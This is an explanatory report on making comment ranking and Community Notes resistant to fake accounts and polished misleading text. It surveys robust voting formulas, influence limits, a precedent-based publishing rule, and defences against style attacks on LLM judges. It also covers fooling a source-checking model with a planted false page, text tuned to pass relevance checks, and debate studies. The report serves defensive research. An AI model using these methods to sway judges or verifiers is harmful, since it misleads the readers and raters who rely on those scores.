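Suppose 11 honest readers rate a comment from 0 to 100 and give it 20, 25, 28, 30, 32, 35, 38, 40, 42, 45 and 50. Both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 35. A group of fake accounts then rates it 100.

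| Ratings | Mean | Median | Capped median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 honest | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| 11 honest, 4 fake | 52 | 40 | 32 |
| 11 honest, 11 fake | 68 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 honest (30 and 40) | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| 2 honest, 3 fake | 74 | 100 | 25 |

Four fake ratings raise the mean by 17 points and the median by 5. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a rating is, so a rating of 100 moves it no more than a rating of 51. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, has a similar effect if it drops enough of them. Dropping four from each end of the 15 ratings gives 40, but dropping three leaves one fake in and gives 46.

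The median resists fake ratings only while honest raters are the majority. In the last row, three fake ratings move the median to 100, further than they move the mean. This is a serious weakness for comments, most of which get few votes. If readers can only vote up or down, the median is just the majority vote.

The last column shows a formula by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, a paper about scoring very large numbers of items when each rater sees only a few. The score is the value of z that makes this sum smallest:

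z² / 2L + the sum of |z − rating| over all ratings

The first term pulls the score towards zero. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is. Allouah and colleagues prove that removing any one rater changes the score by at most the setting L, which is 5 in the table, so F dishonest raters can move it by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median has this property. In the last row, three fake raters raise the capped median from 10 to 25, which is the maximum increase of 3 × 5 = 15.

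The guarantee holds however clever the attackers are and however few honest people have voted. The drawback appears in the fourth row, where two honest readers agree that a comment deserves about 35 but it scores only 10. X's model holds back notes with few ratings in much the same way. Allouah and colleagues also give a version that becomes an ordinary mean once enough people have voted. With ratings between −50 and 50 and the same L of 5, that takes 80 raters, far more than most comments attract.

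They extend the guarantee to a complete voting system that also corrects for harsh and generous raters. It recovers the right scores if enough raters agree after adjusting for how each uses the scale. They suspect, but have not proved, that no system with this kind of cap can guarantee the same when only a majority agrees. If they are right, a site that firmly limits each account's influence has to give up some of its ability to reflect majority opinion.

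The choice of formula also affects how well personalised recommenders resist manipulation. Yan and Van Roy (2009) found in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the common method of predicting a user's tastes from those of similar users can be highly susceptible to fake profiles, while two other classes of algorithm, linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust.

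### Influence that raters have to earn

A fixed cap treats a contributor with a good ten-year record the same as a week-old account. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the influence limiter, a 2007 algorithm that lets a rater's weight grow as they build a record of useful ratings.

The system predicts how much a target reader, or a group that sees the same ranking, will like an item. When someone else rates the item, the system records how far that rating moved the prediction. If the target later rates the item too, the system credits the rater if the earlier rating improved the prediction and debits them if it made the prediction worse. On the next item, it shrinks the rater's effect so that the harm their rating could do is at most their net credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

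Each rater can therefore do at most c/n net harm, so an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c in total across all items. Someone who rates honestly for a year and then cheats can use only the credit earned by the honest ratings. Resnick and Sami also show that raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

Suppose c is 1 and the site wants to protect against 100 fake accounts, so each newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01. At best, each rating helps as much as the allowance lets it harm, which doubles the allowance. After seven such ratings, the allowance exceeds 1. To protect against a million fake accounts, the site would start newcomers at 0.000001, and they would need 20 such ratings to reach 1. Protecting against 10,000 times as many fakes therefore means that each honest newcomer has reduced influence for about 13 more ratings.

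That trade-off is worthwhile but unavoidable. Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of n/c, because a lucky guesser looks like an informed rater until the system has seen many ratings. No useful recommender can therefore resist an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everybody. Identity checks matter even with a perfect formula.

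The guarantee counts only the immediate effect of each rating, so it does not cover a rating meant to mislead the system about items or people later. Oostendorp and Sami point out that it also fails against people who repost old, popular comments, because someone who rates such a copy highly earns credit for a correct prediction without adding any information. The guarantee also needs an honest target whose later ratings show who was right, and there may be no such person for a disputed political note.

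Goyal and colleagues apply a related idea to Community Notes without needing a trusted target. They add one number per rater, called quality sensitivity, to X's formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note quality) + (rater factor × note factor)

X's present model is a special case of the new one, with every rater's sensitivity set to 1. In the new model, someone whose ratings follow note quality closely, after allowing for viewpoint, gets a higher sensitivity and so more influence over other notes. Someone who votes by party or at random gets a lower one. In data from the six months before the 2024 US election, the median rater had almost exactly the same weight as in X's model, the bottom 1% had less than half of that weight, and the top 1% had about 1.45 times as much. The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's model,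 although the test measured each model against its own later estimates, not against the truth.

Goyal and colleagues then took 1,000 real raters and replaced their ratings with party-line votes, random votes or constant approval. These raters' average sensitivity fell to 0.48, while that of honest raters stayed at 1.00. When 100,000 of the 412,381 raters were corrupted, the corrupted raters averaged 0.62 and the honest ones 1.12. The model sorts raters well, but halving the weight of a fake account only means the attacker needs about twice as many.

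More careful attackers' ratings might not lose any weight. The accounts that Selvam and colleagues simulated rate old notes as the model predicts they will. Those predictions include each note's general quality, so the accounts would appear sensitive to quality and would probably get normal weight. Goyal and colleagues say that their method reduces the effect of naive attacks but does not make honest rating the best strategy for everyone.

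### Publishing notes by precedent

Most of these defences make the system wait for more evidence. *Needs More Ratings*, a November 2026 proposal by Alec Laprevotte of Harvard University, describes a test meant to allow earlier decisions while keeping some protection. The test is whether X has already published notes with weaker support, rather than whether the note's score passes 0.40.

The rule keeps the viewpoints and usual generosity that X's model infers for raters, but drops the model's score for the note. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

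- the weight of support, meaning how far ratings exceed each rater's usual generosity, with a cap on each rating;
- the weight of opposition, measured the same way;
- the number of raters;
- the number of raters far from the centre, with a factor of at least 0.35 in size.

A note "dominates" an earlier one if, on both sides, it has at least as much support, at least as many raters and distant raters, and no more opposition. The rule publishes a note if it dominates at least five published notes, no rejected note dominates it, and its total support is at least about eight typical ratings. These conditions must still hold after the program adds one imaginary hostile rating of the greatest possible weight to either side, a requirement called the opposition margin.

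The rule therefore has several properties, which Laprevotte calls axioms and proves for fixed records of raters and notes. If the rule accepts one note, it must accept any note with stronger evidence. A new supportive rating can never remove a note, as it sometimes can under X's scorer. Adding a published precedent can only make the rule more permissive, and adding a rejected one can only make it stricter. The margin also guarantees that a single added rating can't make an accepted note fail the basic test, though two might.

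Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule accepted 105,019 notes, while X had published 91,670. Both selected 69,074 of the same notes, about three quarters of X's, and the rule accepted these a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Only the rule accepted another 35,945 notes, and only X published another 22,596. Among raters whom X had chosen at random, 85.8% of ratings were "helpful" on the notes that only the rule accepted, compared with 86.5% on those that only X published and 92.0% on those that both selected.

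The speed has a price, because some early decisions were wrong by the rule's own standard. About a third of the notes added early no longer met the test by the time X would have locked their status. Rechecking until then would leave 22,351 additions, which 91.0% of the random ratings found helpful. The size of the opposition margin also matters a great deal:

| Hostile ratings a note must withstand | Notes added | Rated helpful by the random sample | Median lead over X |
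|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139,019 | 82.7% | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 35,945 | 85.8% | 0.9 hours |
| 2 | 8,588 | 85.0% | 0.5 hours behind |

With a margin of two, the rule is slower than the system it was meant to speed up, and the added notes are no better.

The margin protects only against people who want to remove a note. Laprevotte proposes running the rule alongside X's system, so that a note appears if either accepts it. An attacker must then defeat both to hide a note, but only one to promote it. A second safeguard, a support-removal margin, requires a note to qualify even without its one or two strongest supportive ratings. The table shows what established accounts could do in simulation, with X's core model used in place of its full system.

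| | Core model alone | With the rule | With the rule and one supporter removed | With two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published notes hidden by one account | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Published notes hidden by at most five | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% |
| Pending notes promoted by at most five | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| Pending notes promoted by at most ten | 18.3% | 48.0% | 43.5% | 27.2% |
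| Notes added | – | 35,945 | 19,927 | 10,141 |
| Median lead over X, in hours | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The rule's best result is that it greatly reduces the power of one hostile account. Against five accounts the improvement is modest, and the rule makes five accounts more than four times as effective at promoting notes. Removing that advantage loses nearly all the time the rule saves. However the eight numbers are set, a note that appears after fewer ratings needs fewer fake ratings.

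Laprevotte's proofs also assume that nobody tampers with the precedents. If attackers got a few weak notes published, those notes would become precedents for others, so a working system would need some way to remove bad precedents.

### What the defences cost honest users

The most obvious drawback of these defences is delay. *Needs More Ratings* cites research in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement, and puts the average delay at 26 hours, so a 30-minute hold adds little. Requiring more ratings does more harm, because many notes stop receiving any after the first day. Truong and colleagues cite a fall in the share of notes rated helpful, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Stricter rules may explain part of this, but so might the growing number of notes competing for raters.

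The influence limiter gives newcomers very little weight at first, and the precedent rule ignores anyone whose first rating came after its records were last updated. The precedent rule therefore stops new fake accounts from affecting rankings until the next update, but it also excludes people who join because of a breaking story in their own town or profession.

The hardest harm to measure is the harm to honest people who happen to agree. Thirty nurses who follow the same accounts and rate the same health notes would produce matching ratings, as would the few contributors who read a small language. Correlated-rater detection could wrongly flag either group as one person with many phones. Selvam and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Even the accurate detector in the study of vote rigging on the Korean portals may have flagged hundreds of innocent people.

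Weighting raters by agreement carries a milder form of the same risk. Goyal and colleagues found only a slight tendency for people with strong viewpoints to get lower quality sensitivity (correlation −0.075), and almost no difference between the two sides. But someone who is right when most raters are wrong would also lose weight, and can't be told apart from a careless rater in the data.

### Open data helps both sides

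The code and ratings that X publishes help attackers as well as auditors, and Selvam and colleagues conclude that X can't make an attack meaningfully harder to prepare without giving up transparency. The builders knew about this problem early on. One of them says in *The Making of Community Notes* that they could not simply add up the votes because the data and algorithm were open.

Researchers used the same files to find the weaknesses. The studies of synthetic consensus, buried notes, very active raters and the precedent rule all used X's data or code. In public comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), one contributor argues that openness lets outside researchers help find and fix faults, and gives the example of a new scoring method that X began testing in November 2025 after public criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

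Meta keeps its scoring private, but this does not seem to have made the system safe from manipulation. *Needs More Ratings* cites a March 2026 Oversight Board assessment that judged the system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries. Evidence from one platform is limited, and outsiders can't check how serious the problem is.

X might benefit from publishing ratings after two weeks instead of two days. By then each note's status has locked, so auditors could still check every verdict, but attackers could no longer look up how close a live note is to the threshold. Attackers could still train on old notes and position their accounts, so the delay would make the attack less precise but not prevent it. The delay would also stop outsiders from exposing an operation while it was under way.

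### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker learns about the defence. Mathematical guarantees are the most secure against this. The cap by Allouah and colleagues holds whatever ratings an attacker chooses, and the influence limiter limits immediate damage for any sequence of ratings. However, both guarantees depend on the number of fake accounts, and neither paper reports a trial on a live comment section.

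The experiments on Community Notes used less flexible opponents. Goyal and colleagues simulated corrupted raters that followed fixed patterns and did not react when their ratings lost weight. *Needs More Ratings* set a demanding test by giving accounts the greatest possible weight and letting new ones choose their side, but the accounts did not spend months shaping their histories or planting weak precedents. Selvam and colleagues did simulate accounts that build histories, but only against the core model.

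Real opponents attack X's live safeguards every day and presumably adapt to them, but X has not published how many attempts the safeguards stop. The clearest public record of attackers adapting comes from Naver, where groups responded to limits on clicking by using cheap extra accounts and human volunteers, until the portal stopped ranking comments by votes. Researchers could run a harder test of Community Notes with material that is already public. They would switch on every safeguard in X's published code, then let a simulated attacker see which notes get through, change its accounts and try again.

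## How can selection resist polished but misleading text?

Limits on accounts and votes don't help when honest people like a misleading comment. A site then has to check the text itself, give raters better information, or choose the displayed comments as a set so that one bad choice does less damage.

### Evidence before wording

The three checks that exposed badly sourced health notes also offer a way to decide which notes to publish. Under the scheme by Wu and colleagues, a note has to pass all three, for relevance, correctness and helpfulness, so its chance of passing is a product:

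P(pass) = P(relevant) × P(correct, if relevant) × P(helpful, if relevant and correct)

For the notes the crowd approved, this is 0.893 × 0.843 × 0.973, or about 0.73. Any one check can reject a note, so good wording can't make up for a bad source, whereas it can when a judge gives one overall score.

The order of three pass-or-fail checks doesn't affect which notes survive. But a correct result on the second check means little if the note's sources are irrelevant. That check looks for distortion of the sources, and a note that cites a page on another subject distorts nothing. The helpfulness model would probably miss the problem too, because its input includes the note's wording but not its links.

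The order of ranking and checking also matters when a site can't check every comment. Suppose a thread has 1,000 comments and the site can check 50. If it sorts by predicted helpfulness and checks the top 50, which comments get checked depends on polish, and a plain, accurate comment in 300th place stays there. Checking evidence first avoids this, but the site then has to check every comment that makes a factual claim.

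X screens its AI note writers mainly for wording. According to Miller and colleagues, a new account must submit 50 test notes, and a classifier for harassment and abuse must clear at least 98% of them. ClaimOpinion, the model that predicts raters' reactions, also scores the notes. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth. An account could therefore qualify with 15 notes that score worse than 95% of the helpful ones. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, five failed on ClaimOpinion, and the paper lists none that failed the link or abuse tests.

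Wu and colleagues trained a small helpfulness model on the crowd's verdicts. It matched those verdicts 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for the same small model without the training. The trained model also rejected 246 of the 281 notes that had sound sources but that the crowd had voted down. Some of those were probably unnecessary or off the point, but others may have been accurate notes that raters disliked. Using this model last prevents a badly sourced note from being selected for its popular wording, but the model can still reject a well-sourced note because its wording is unpopular.

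### Misleading the verifier

The correctness check compares a comment only with its sources, so a writer could pass it by publishing a false page, linking to it and reporting it accurately. The comment would also pass the relevance check, because the page discusses the claim. A verifier would therefore need to judge whether the source is reliable, which language models do imperfectly. For example, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 find evidence about a study that a post had misrepresented. The model chose a press release, while the human writer had found the original article in the *BMJ*, a medical journal.

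Long pages can also be exploited, because the checking model receives only the passage of each page most similar to the post. An honest article might quote a rumour at length and reject it several paragraphs later. If a post repeats the rumour, the most similar passage would probably be the quotation, so a comment citing the article in support of the rumour could look faithful to the article.

Writers can also tune text to look relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues generated sentences that raised passages in search results and mostly got past spam filters. Nobody seems to have tried them on a staged checker, but they might pass its relevance check, which measures something similar to what the rankers measure.

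The scheme suits Community Notes better than it suits ordinary comments, because notes have to cite a source. A shopkeeper who writes under a news article that Saturday takings have doubled may have nothing to link to. A site could check only the comments that cite something, but writers could avoid the checks by leaving out links.

### Removing the effect of style

"Style control" is a common way to correct for a judge's stylistic preferences. The operator fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from features such as length and the number of headings, then subtracts the prediction. Yang and colleagues tried this against their attack on LLM judges, first with a simple linear model and then with a more flexible one that used 18 features. They also had a language model rewrite every answer to remove its style before the judge scored it. The table shows average scores on AlpacaEval,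 a set of chatbot questions, when judges scored one answer at a time on a 9-point scale.

| Defence | Original answers | Edited answers | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.35 | 8.55 | 2.19 |
| Linear style control | 6.39 | 8.57 | 2.19 |
| Flexible style control | 6.32 | 8.48 | 2.16 |
| Rewriting to remove style | 6.29 | 6.67 | 0.38 |

Style control did almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the attack exploits subtler preferences than the measured features capture.

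Rewriting removed most of the gain. On the other benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, it cut the gain from 2.41 points to 0.06, but the original answers lost 0.64 points, which suggests that rewriting also removed some of what made them good. Rewriting also adds a model call for every comment. The figures compare the same answers before and after rewriting, so they don't show how well an attacker would do by tuning answers to survive it.

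Detection worked poorly. Another model read the judge's explanations and flagged verdicts that seemed to depend on style. It flagged 79.5% of the edited answers and 80.8% of the untouched ones on AlpacaEval, and 2.8% and 6.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto. A separate detector caught every prompt injection (text that tells the judge what to do) but none of the style edits.

A site could go further than one rewrite by making several neutral paraphrases of each comment and using their median or lowest score. If a polished comment scores 8 as posted and its five paraphrases score 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the median is 6 and the lowest is 5. If the scores vary only by chance, the lowest of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations below a comment's typical score, while the median will be close to it. The lowest score therefore suits a display threshold, where a wrong approval is harmful, and the median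 suits ordering a page. Either would take about ten model calls per comment instead of one, and a loose paraphrase can turn "nine of 40 shops" into "some shops". Yang and colleagues tested only a single rewrite.

In one test, using three paraphrased versions of the judge's instructions, with one picked at random each time, cut the attack's average gain by about 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77 points. This defence takes little effort, but it leaves most of the gain in place.

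Combining judges should help against an attack tuned to one of them, since most of the successful edits failed on another judge. If one judge's score rises from 6 to 8.5 while two others stay at 6, the mean rises to 6.8 but the median stays at 6. However, all five judges favoured both length and italics, and a median can't remove a bias that every judge shares. An attacker who can see the combined score can also tune a comment to raise it.

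Developers can also generate polished versions of a comment with the same content and train the scorer to give them all the same score. This teaches the scorer to ignore the tricks in the training set, but it may still respond to others, just as the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues produced more confident answers. A fair test would use kinds of edits left out of training. No such test on comment ranking seems to exist.

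### Certified limits

A certified defence comes with a proof that no edit of a stated kind can change a score by more than a stated amount. One way to build one is to keep a random sample of a comment's words, score the fragment between 0 and 1, repeat this many times and average the scores. If the comment has n words, each sample keeps m of them and an attacker has replaced d, then

largest possible change in the average = 1 − C(n − d, m) ÷ C(n, m)

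where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words from n. The fraction is the share of samples that contain none of the replaced words. Those samples are identical before and after the attack, so their scores are too, and only the remaining samples can differ.

For a comment of 100 words with samples of 10, the limits are:

| Words replaced | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
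| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

This also limits changes in rank. If one comment's average is 0.25 above another's, replacing two words in the lower one can't put it ahead. But the scorer has to judge ten-word fragments, which contain little of an argument. And a language model that polishes a comment usually changes far more than five words, so the guarantee is almost no help against the rewrites that matter most here. The method is better suited to filters that people evade by changing a word or two.

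### Showing raters the evidence

Raters often approve notes that misuse their sources, so a natural remedy is to show them what the sources contain. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several ways of doing this. Paid raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as a measure of its confidence.

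The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of help for the people judging the hard sentences. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the hard sentences. But as raters gained practice, even this plain evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

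*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar result with an early version of ChatGPT. People relied on its explanations even when the explanations were wrong. Showing explanations both for and against a claim reduced this problem, but was not significantly better than showing the retrieved passages alone. The evidence therefore favours a modest change to Community Notes, in which X would display the relevant passage from each cited page beside the note. This would help raters who have only a few seconds and reveal when a cited page never mentions the claim. It would not help with a false page or a fact that no cited page contains.

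### Letting AI systems argue over a note

Li and colleagues, who named helpfulness hacking, suggest a more ambitious way to help raters. One AI system would attack a note by checking its sources, looking for counter-evidence and testing its logic, another would defend it, and the rater would judge. Li and colleagues offer this as a research direction and report no test, but other researchers have tested similar debates on factual claims.

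In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims as true or false before and after talking to AI advisers. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered questions. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debater was Claude Opus 4.5, and participants chose between a true and a false statement on less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

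| Share of correct judgements | One adviser, before → after | Two debaters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 study, when the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, just over half of the people who had started with the right one changed their minds. Any site that plans to show raters one AI assessment of each comment faces a similar risk, because someone who manipulates that assessment influences every rater at once. A bridging model would then count the raters' shared mistake as agreement between camps.

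The gains were fairly modest, though. In the newer study, people who had seen a debate answered only 57.6% of two-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also tested less capable language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Style can sway the judge of a debate too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in short detective stories. They made one side wordier, heavier in jargon, more reliant on fallacies or quicker to repeat its early points. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. The study included only debates in which the change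 had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average debate may be less vulnerable.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle for comments. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, while a rater on X may spend ten seconds on a note. Ten ratings through debate would take volunteers nearly two hours instead of less than two minutes, and most pending notes already lack raters. Debate might still be worth the time for a few widely seen posts whose notes have stalled.

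### Choosing comments as a set

The defences so far apply to one comment at a time. A site can also choose the top comments as a group, so that a single style or camp can't fill the page. This is the aim of justified representation, which Revel and colleagues took from research on electing committees.

Suppose a site has n users and room to show k comments. A set of k comments satisfies the rule if, in every group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one user approves of a comment in the set. Applying the rule doesn't require information about users' politics, because the approvals determine the groups.

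Revel and colleagues illustrate it with six users, three red and three blue, and three places. A group of two therefore deserves representation. The following approvals produce the outcome they describe:

| Comment | Who approves | Share of red | Share of blue | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red 1, Red 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Blue 1, Blue 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | Red 3, Blue 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
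| D | Red 3, Blue 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E | Red 3, Blue 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ranking by diverse approval picks C, D and E, so two people get everything they like and the other four get nothing. Red 1 and Red 2 form a large enough group with a shared favourite, and so do Blue 1 and Blue 2. Justified representation therefore requires A, B and one of the other three.

The total diverse approval falls from 1 to 1/3. Revel and colleagues call the ratio between the two totals the price of representation, which here is 3. They prove that for diverse approval this ratio can never exceed the number of places, a limit this example reaches. If the users divide into a few groups that each share a favourite comment, the limit falls to k/(k − g) for g groups and k places, or 1.25 for two groups and ten places. For a text classifier there is no general limit, because it may give its lowest scores to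 the comments that a large group wants.

They then tested the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, the consultation tool, in two sessions of about 300 people. For each of ten questions, a program chose eight comments, once with the rule and once without it.

| Comments ranked by | Users with no comment they approve of, without the rule | With the rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
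| Diverse approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API's "bridging" attributes | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A price of 1.06 means giving up about 6% of the total score, which is a small loss for bringing in most of the people who had been left out. The last price is misleading because the comments selected by Perspective's scores already satisfied the rule for all ten questions. An exact method would have kept those comments, giving a price of 1, but the program used a faster approximate method that gave places to comments the rule didn't require.

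Participants had voted on only a few comments each, so the approvals include a model's predictions for the rest. Revel and colleagues also reordered old comments without showing anyone the new order, so the test didn't measure how readers would react.

### What fake accounts can claim

The same guarantee protects anyone who can produce enough accounts. Suppose 600 honest people use a thread with ten places, and someone adds x fake accounts that approve only their own comment. The fakes are a cohesive group, and because they approve of nothing else, only their own comment can represent them. They are sure of a place once

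x ≥ (600 + x) / 10

which first holds at x = 67, since 67 is more than 66.7. No honest user has to like the comment, and it can be false. At the 2018 price of a one-day Korean portal account, 67 accounts would cost about $56.

An attacker who wants more places has to divide the accounts into groups, each with its own comment:

| Places guaranteed | Accounts per comment | Total fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
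| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 |
| 5 | 120 | 600 |

The fakes' guaranteed share of the page is therefore roughly their share of the users. That can be better than sorting by upvotes, where 67 accounts could fill the whole page if no honest comment had as many as 67 approvals. It is worse than diverse approval if the fakes all seem to belong to one camp, because diverse approval would score their comment zero. The fakes also increase the group size needed for a guaranteed place, so an honest group of 60 that had one among 600 users loses it when there are 667.

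Revel and colleagues do not specify which users should count. If only the 30 people who voted in a small thread count, four fake accounts are enough to qualify for protection. If a million registered users count, a group needs 100,000 members, so the rule would almost never protect anyone. Counting the people who saw the thread seems a reasonable compromise, though a manipulator's accounts can open the page too. The rule therefore depends on proof that accounts are genuine even more than a simple vote count does.

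### Planning for a bad choice

A site can also assume that some of the comments it chooses will turn out to be false or manipulated, and pick a set that is still useful without them. Suppose readers want to know six things about the closure of Mill Street, and the site can show three comments. Comment A covers shop takings, ambulance access, parking and buses. B covers takings and ambulance access, C covers parking and buses, D covers noise, and E covers cost.

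| Chosen comments | Topics covered | Topics left if the worst one goes |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, E | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, D | 5 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 |

The usual choice is A, D and E, which together cover every topic. But if A proves false and moderators remove it, the remaining comments cover only noise and cost. The most cautious choice covers only four topics, but it still covers all four if moderators remove any one comment.

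Computer scientists study how to choose a set that stays valuable after some items are removed, a problem called robust submodular maximisation. "Submodular" means that an item adds less when the set already covers much of the same ground. Trying every combination would take too long for a large thread, so the usual methods fill some places with overlapping items as backups and fill the rest one at a time with whichever item adds most. Researchers have proved that some of these methods keep a fixed fraction of the best achievable value after the worst removals, as long as the number of removals is small compared with the number of places.

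For comments, the backups should come from different authors, since one person could write both A and B. The site must also decide in advance how many bad comments to expect. This approach limits the damage only after somebody has noticed the problem.

### True comments that mislead

None of these defences reliably stops a comment that is true and properly sourced but misleads by leaving something out. The resident who dislikes the Mill Street closure could write: "In the council's survey, nine shops reported lower takings. Residents have also asked whether ambulances can get through." Both sentences are true, and the link to the survey works. A neutral paraphrase would leave out the same facts, and combining judges would not supply them.

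A strict correctness check might reveal that 26 shops in the same survey reported higher takings, because Wu and colleagues count selective framing as an error. It would not reveal the ambulance service's answer, which is in a document the comment doesn't cite.

A verifier could look for evidence itself instead of relying on the writer's links. Wu and colleagues tested this on health notes. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the sources o3 found as more useful than the human writer's in 66% of cases and less useful in 22%. But a search for missing facts will always find some, because a two-sentence comment leaves out nearly everything about its subject. Someone still has to decide which omissions would change a reader's mind, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will often disagree.

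An opposing AI debater would have a reason to bring up the ambulance service's answer if it found that answer. A site could also show the first comment alongside another that contains the answer, but only if somebody has written one and the ranking has not buried it.
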